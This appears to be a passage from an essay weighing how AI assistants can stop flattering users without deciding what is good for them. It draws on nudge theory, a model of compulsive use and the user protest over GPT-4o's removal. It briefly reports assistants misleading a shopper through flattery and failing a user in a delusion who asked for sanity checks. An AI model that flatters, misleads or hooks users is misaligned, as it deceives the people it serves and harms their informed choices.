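People can disagree with a developer about what is good for them, and they can change their own minds a year later. An assistant can stop flattering people without deciding what is good for them, because it only has to stick to what the evidence supports. Steering people towards a better life is harder to justify, because someone has to decide what counts as better. The main proposals differ over whether that should be the user, the developer or the public.

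### When the adviser shapes the judgement

A nudge, such as a reminder or a default, steers people's choices without removing any option. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed that nudges should make people better off by their own judgment. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) explains that this test is easy to apply when someone's wishes are clear from the start. For example, a heart patient who forgets his pills wants a text reminder beforehand and is glad of it afterwards.

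Sunstein imagines a harder case, in which a patient named Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation. He has it if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. He would be equally content either way, so his approval afterwards cannot show which advice was better.

An assistant is often in the doctor's position. If someone is wondering whether to leave a job, an assistant that emphasizes years of boredom might lead them to leave and be glad they did, while one that emphasizes the mortgage might lead them to stay and be just as glad, and both replies could be true.

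Sunstein answers by looking directly at how people fare, or at what well-informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. Approval afterwards is still useful because it rules out advice that people come to regret. In *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, the economist Robert Sugden (2017) replies that this approval may not last. If Thomas reads a website about the risks just before surgery, he may wish he had refused. Sugden doubts that people have stable hidden preferences for an adviser to uncover. *Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* accepts that people construct their preferences as they choose, but argues that we can still judge some choices to be bad.

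### Why more use need not mean more benefit

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues, described earlier through a party guest who keeps eating crisps, covers the simpler case of a person whose impulsive self can keep them viewing after their thoughtful self has had enough. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the thoughtful self.
- W is the value of the time an item takes.
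- q is the chance, after each item, that the thoughtful self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self.

If the person visits at all, then on average

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers the items they viewed only because they were hooked. Both terms raise usage, but the second lowers the benefit.

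Gripping content is often better too. Suppose W is 1, the person wants five items on average, and an item's value v rises with its grip p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p.

| Chance that an item hooks the person | Items viewed | Benefit of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 6 | 3.5 |
| 75% | 8 | 2.5 |
| 85.5% | 10.9 | About 0 |

The person was better off when the number of items rose from five to six, but every later rise made them worse off. Beyond the last row, the person stops visiting.

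Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most-used content is not the most beneficial, there are only two reasons. Either it hooks people more, or it holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a series of long instructional videos where one short one would do. An assistant that spread a simple answer over ten messages would be an example of the second.

A company can look for signs that its content is hooking people. One sign is that fewer people visit but they stay longer. Another is that many people leave when prompted to take a break, since those who still want more will carry on.

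The model fits an assistant less closely than it fits a video feed, because a user has to write the next message, which gives the thoughtful self more chances to stop. It also assumes an answer to this section's question by counting only the thoughtful self's benefit. Sugden accepts that approach for people who admit they have a problem with self-control. That approach does not help with Thomas, who has no settled wish to defend against temptation.

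### The case for immediate preference

A user knows their own marriage, budget and religion, while an assistant may have only a few paragraphs about them. People also disagree about what makes a life go well. The faith benchmark described earlier would penalise an assistant for a gap that many users would not mind. Denton and colleagues, who want to move away from immediate preference, acknowledge that standards of well-being vary between cultures. Anderson and colleagues take seriously the worry that users would find an assistant trained for long-term well-being intrusive or moralising and stop using it.

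On this view, a developer should give people what they ask for and prefer, and let them run their own lives. Another advantage is that nobody at the company needs a theory of what makes a life good.

But respect for people's judgement is a weak argument for training on their ratings. The television shopper in the earlier experiment approved of the assistant because it had misled them. Respecting their judgement would have meant giving them accurate information and letting them decide. Such respect is a reason to follow people's informed wishes, which a thumbs-up may not reveal.

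### A mode that people choose

Anderson and colleagues would have assistants serve users' immediate preferences by default, and would add at least one widely available mode aimed at long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it should briefly explain why, citing the evidence or the user's own goals. The user could overrule it, change the goal or switch modes, and the company would have to disclose what each mode is trained for.

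This proposal mostly avoids paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. Sunstein considers even a satnav mildly paternalistic, because it is meant to choose a better route than the driver would, though the driver still chooses the destination. Sugden thinks this use of the word is too broad, since it would also cover mechanics and gardeners hired for their expertise. Similarly, someone who picks a coach has asked for the coach's criticism.

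The right to overrule the coach creates a problem. A user might set it up in January to stop them seeking reassurance, then switch it off on a bad evening in March. If it switches off immediately, it fails when the user most needs it. If switching it off takes a day, the user is held to the January decision even when they have good reasons to change it. Users could choose the length of the delay in advance, as gamblers do when they lock their own accounts for a fixed period. That seems a reasonable compromise for habits people already want to break, but a poor one for goals they may outgrow.

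### Counting long-run and collective effects

Denton and colleagues use the term "alignment myopia" for current practice, which they say focuses narrowly on immediate preferences and neglects later consequences. They want developers to consider how repeated use affects people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of who they are, and to do this in alignment as a whole, not only in an optional mode.

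Their best argument against relying on individual choice is that some choices affect other people. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a question on a public forum, and each answer is worth 0.005 points to each of the other 999. Asking an assistant privately instead gains a person 3 points but costs the others about 5 points combined. If everyone switches, each person gains 3 points and loses about 5, even though each is better off switching whatever the others do. A coach that served each user's long-term interests perfectly would therefore recommend the switch.

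Denton and colleagues describe several possible losses of this kind. People who learn less for themselves may add less to shared knowledge, and people who take their troubles to an assistant may take less part in the public grief and anger that lead to collective action. They also cite research suggesting that AI makes people's ideas more alike. Much of the rest is conjecture, and they often present it as researchers' speculation or caution. The evidence for effects on individuals, such as lost practice at a skill, is much stronger.

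They ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what horizon, by which values, and who gains and loses. They do not want to replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of welfare. Publishing these answers would make the choice visible, but it would not settle who is entitled to make it, and a company would still be deciding for hundreds of millions of people.

### Product design and outside rules

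A fourth view is that developers should leave the model's training alone and change the product around it, or that governments should regulate that product. A company can add a break reminder in a week and remove it if it fails, whereas retraining a model is slow and can have side effects. The company can also add a reminder without taking a position on how anyone should live. Governments have used similar measures elsewhere, such as calorie labels in restaurants and graphic warnings on cigarette packets. Rules can apply to every company, so a firm that makes its product less compulsive doesn't have to lose customers to one that doesn't. Rules can also address collective harms that no user has a reason to prevent alone.

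As described earlier, Anderson and colleagues object that such features would have to keep counteracting a model trained to please. Kleinberg and colleagues give another reason for doubt, which is that a feature's effect depends on the content. A break has little effect on someone reading useful material but a large effect on someone who is hooked. Similarly, a reminder after 30 minutes would interrupt a student doing good work but miss a user who asks for reassurance for two minutes at a time, ten times a day. To tell these users apart, the product would need to assess what was happening in the conversation, which again raises the question of what the model should count as good.

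Denton and colleagues concede that alignment is only one of many places to intervene, so they could accept most of these measures. The disagreement is over whether the measures would be enough.

### Does opting in reach the people who need it?

Some people choose to restrict themselves. Sugden cites a news report about a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, whose users locked about 3,000 of their accounts a week with a "panic button". That is one user in 900 each week, or at most about 6% in a year. Sunstein found that 70% of about 200 people surveyed agreed that they had some issue with self-control. Sugden objects that the question covered any issue, however small, in any part of life, and began by telling people that many others had one. Admitting to a weakness in a survey is also much easier than locking an account.

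An optional, franker mode for assistants would probably miss many of the people at risk. Someone who is sure that the assistant has confirmed their suspicions has no reason to turn it on. In the trial described earlier, more than half of the people who tried three versions of an assistant chose the flattering one. Even asking for frankness may not be enough. Anderson and colleagues cite a report of a user who fell into a delusion and repeatedly asked the chatbot for a sanity check, without getting one that worked.

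Turning the mode on for everyone would reach more people but would also annoy more. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users are at risk. If 10% of them opt in, the mode reaches 5. If it is on by default and 20% of all users turn it off, it reaches 40 of those at risk, along with 760 people who don't need it. If each at-risk user it reaches gains 1 point, the default does more good than opting in only if each of the other 760 loses less than about 0.046 points. The loss might be that small if the mode only made the assistant's tone slightly franker, but it would be too large if the mode acted as a coach that questions every request.

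But leaving the mode off by default also influences what users choose. Sunstein imagines Mary, who would come to prefer whichever health plan her employer enrolled her in, cheap or expensive. Users may similarly be content with an agreeable assistant because it was the default, so their contentment is weak evidence that it should be. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults, labels and menu layout can steer people, and want auditors to check them. A company could also have new users try each role and then require them to choose one. This wouldn't help people who choose badly, but nobody would get a flattering assistant merely because it was the default.

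### Refusing flattery and steering a life

An assistant can decline to call a bad plan brilliant and still leave the decision to the user. For example, it can say that the user's savings would last four months and that the budget omits most of the costs, then help with the plan anyway. This gives the user better information without changing their goals. People who favour following users' immediate preferences have little reason to object, because a choice based on false praise is not an informed one.

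An assistant starts steering a user when it acts on its own view of what the user should want. It might give only hints to someone who asked for an essay, or keep suggesting that a contented single person find a partner. These actions need a justification other than accuracy, such as the user's earlier request for a coach or a school's rules about homework.

Informing someone is hard to separate from steering them in two cases. First, an honest adviser still has to choose which facts to mention first, and Thomas's doctor could steer him using only true statements. Giving the main considerations on both sides reduces this influence but does not remove it. Second, when someone asks for reassurance for the twentieth time, pointing out the pattern adds information and leaves the decision with them. Refusing to answer would be steering, and would be justified only if the user had agreed to it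 beforehand or there was a serious danger.

### The protest over GPT-4o

OpenAI faced this disagreement on 7 August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o that April. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that people mourned models that had served as therapists, friends and romantic partners. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

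Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts, but the two groups did not clearly differ in how often they expressed grief or attachment. One user compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent yanking the plate away", whereas Anderson and colleagues use a parent who refuses a child sweets as an example of good care.

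The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts over eight months and classified them with a language model. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count towards two reasons.

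Those who favour serving users' immediate preferences can point to the people who lost GPT-4o after building their work around it, and who knew better than OpenAI what it was worth to them. Supporters of an optional mode think the main mistake was removing the choice. But many of the protesters wanted warmth from GPT-4o and might never have chosen a coaching mode.

People concerned with long-run effects can see the protest itself as a sign of harm. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety concern. The paper suggests that the protest reflects grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. This reading needs evidence beyond the protest, because people also object when they lose a good doctor or a good friend. Users' testimony could not settle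 whether the model was good for them if gratitude counted as evidence of benefit and protest as evidence of harm, or the reverse. In Wu's results, many posts gave reasons unrelated to attachment, so grief is also an incomplete explanation.

Advocates of better product design can avoid the argument about attachment, because their proposals would soften the loss of a model whether or not the relationship was good for the user. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice, and users protested again. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said relationships with chatbots were no longer an abstract concern.

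OpenAI's position combined several of these views. In a post, Altman called the sudden removal of models that people relied on for work "a mistake", according to Futurism's *Selling Shovels*. In the same post, quoted in Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*, he worried about users being "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being (however they define it)". He left users to define their well-being, but "unknowingly" implies that the company might notice the harm before they do.

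OpenAI's actions were just as mixed. In an update on 8 August 2025, the day after it removed GPT-4o, it said it would watch usage while deciding how long to keep the old models (quoted in Willison, 2025). But usage data can't show whether a model helps people or hooks them. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had selected. This could protect people who would never opt in to a safeguard, but it overrode the choice of model that protesters had just won back.

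Neither Lai nor Wu could tell whether the protesters were better or worse off months later, because both studied only posts. Even with a good follow-up study, people might still disagree about the well-being of a user who talks to a companion model every evening, sees less of their friends, and never regrets it. If well-being is pleasure, this user is doing well as long as the evenings stay pleasant. If it is getting what one wants, they are doing well as long as they would still want this after learning what they had lost. If it is flourishing, meaning the development of one's human capacities, they may be missing something important even if they are content.

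Anderson and colleagues draw on the flourishing tradition without requiring anyone to accept it. For the misled shopper, or for Hailey, who came to distrust her own judgment and worried about it, all three accounts support the same conclusion, so a developer can act without choosing between them. Only the third gives a reason to act against the contented user's settled wishes. Since people disagree deeply about what flourishing requires, a company should tell this user about the likely harms and let them decide.
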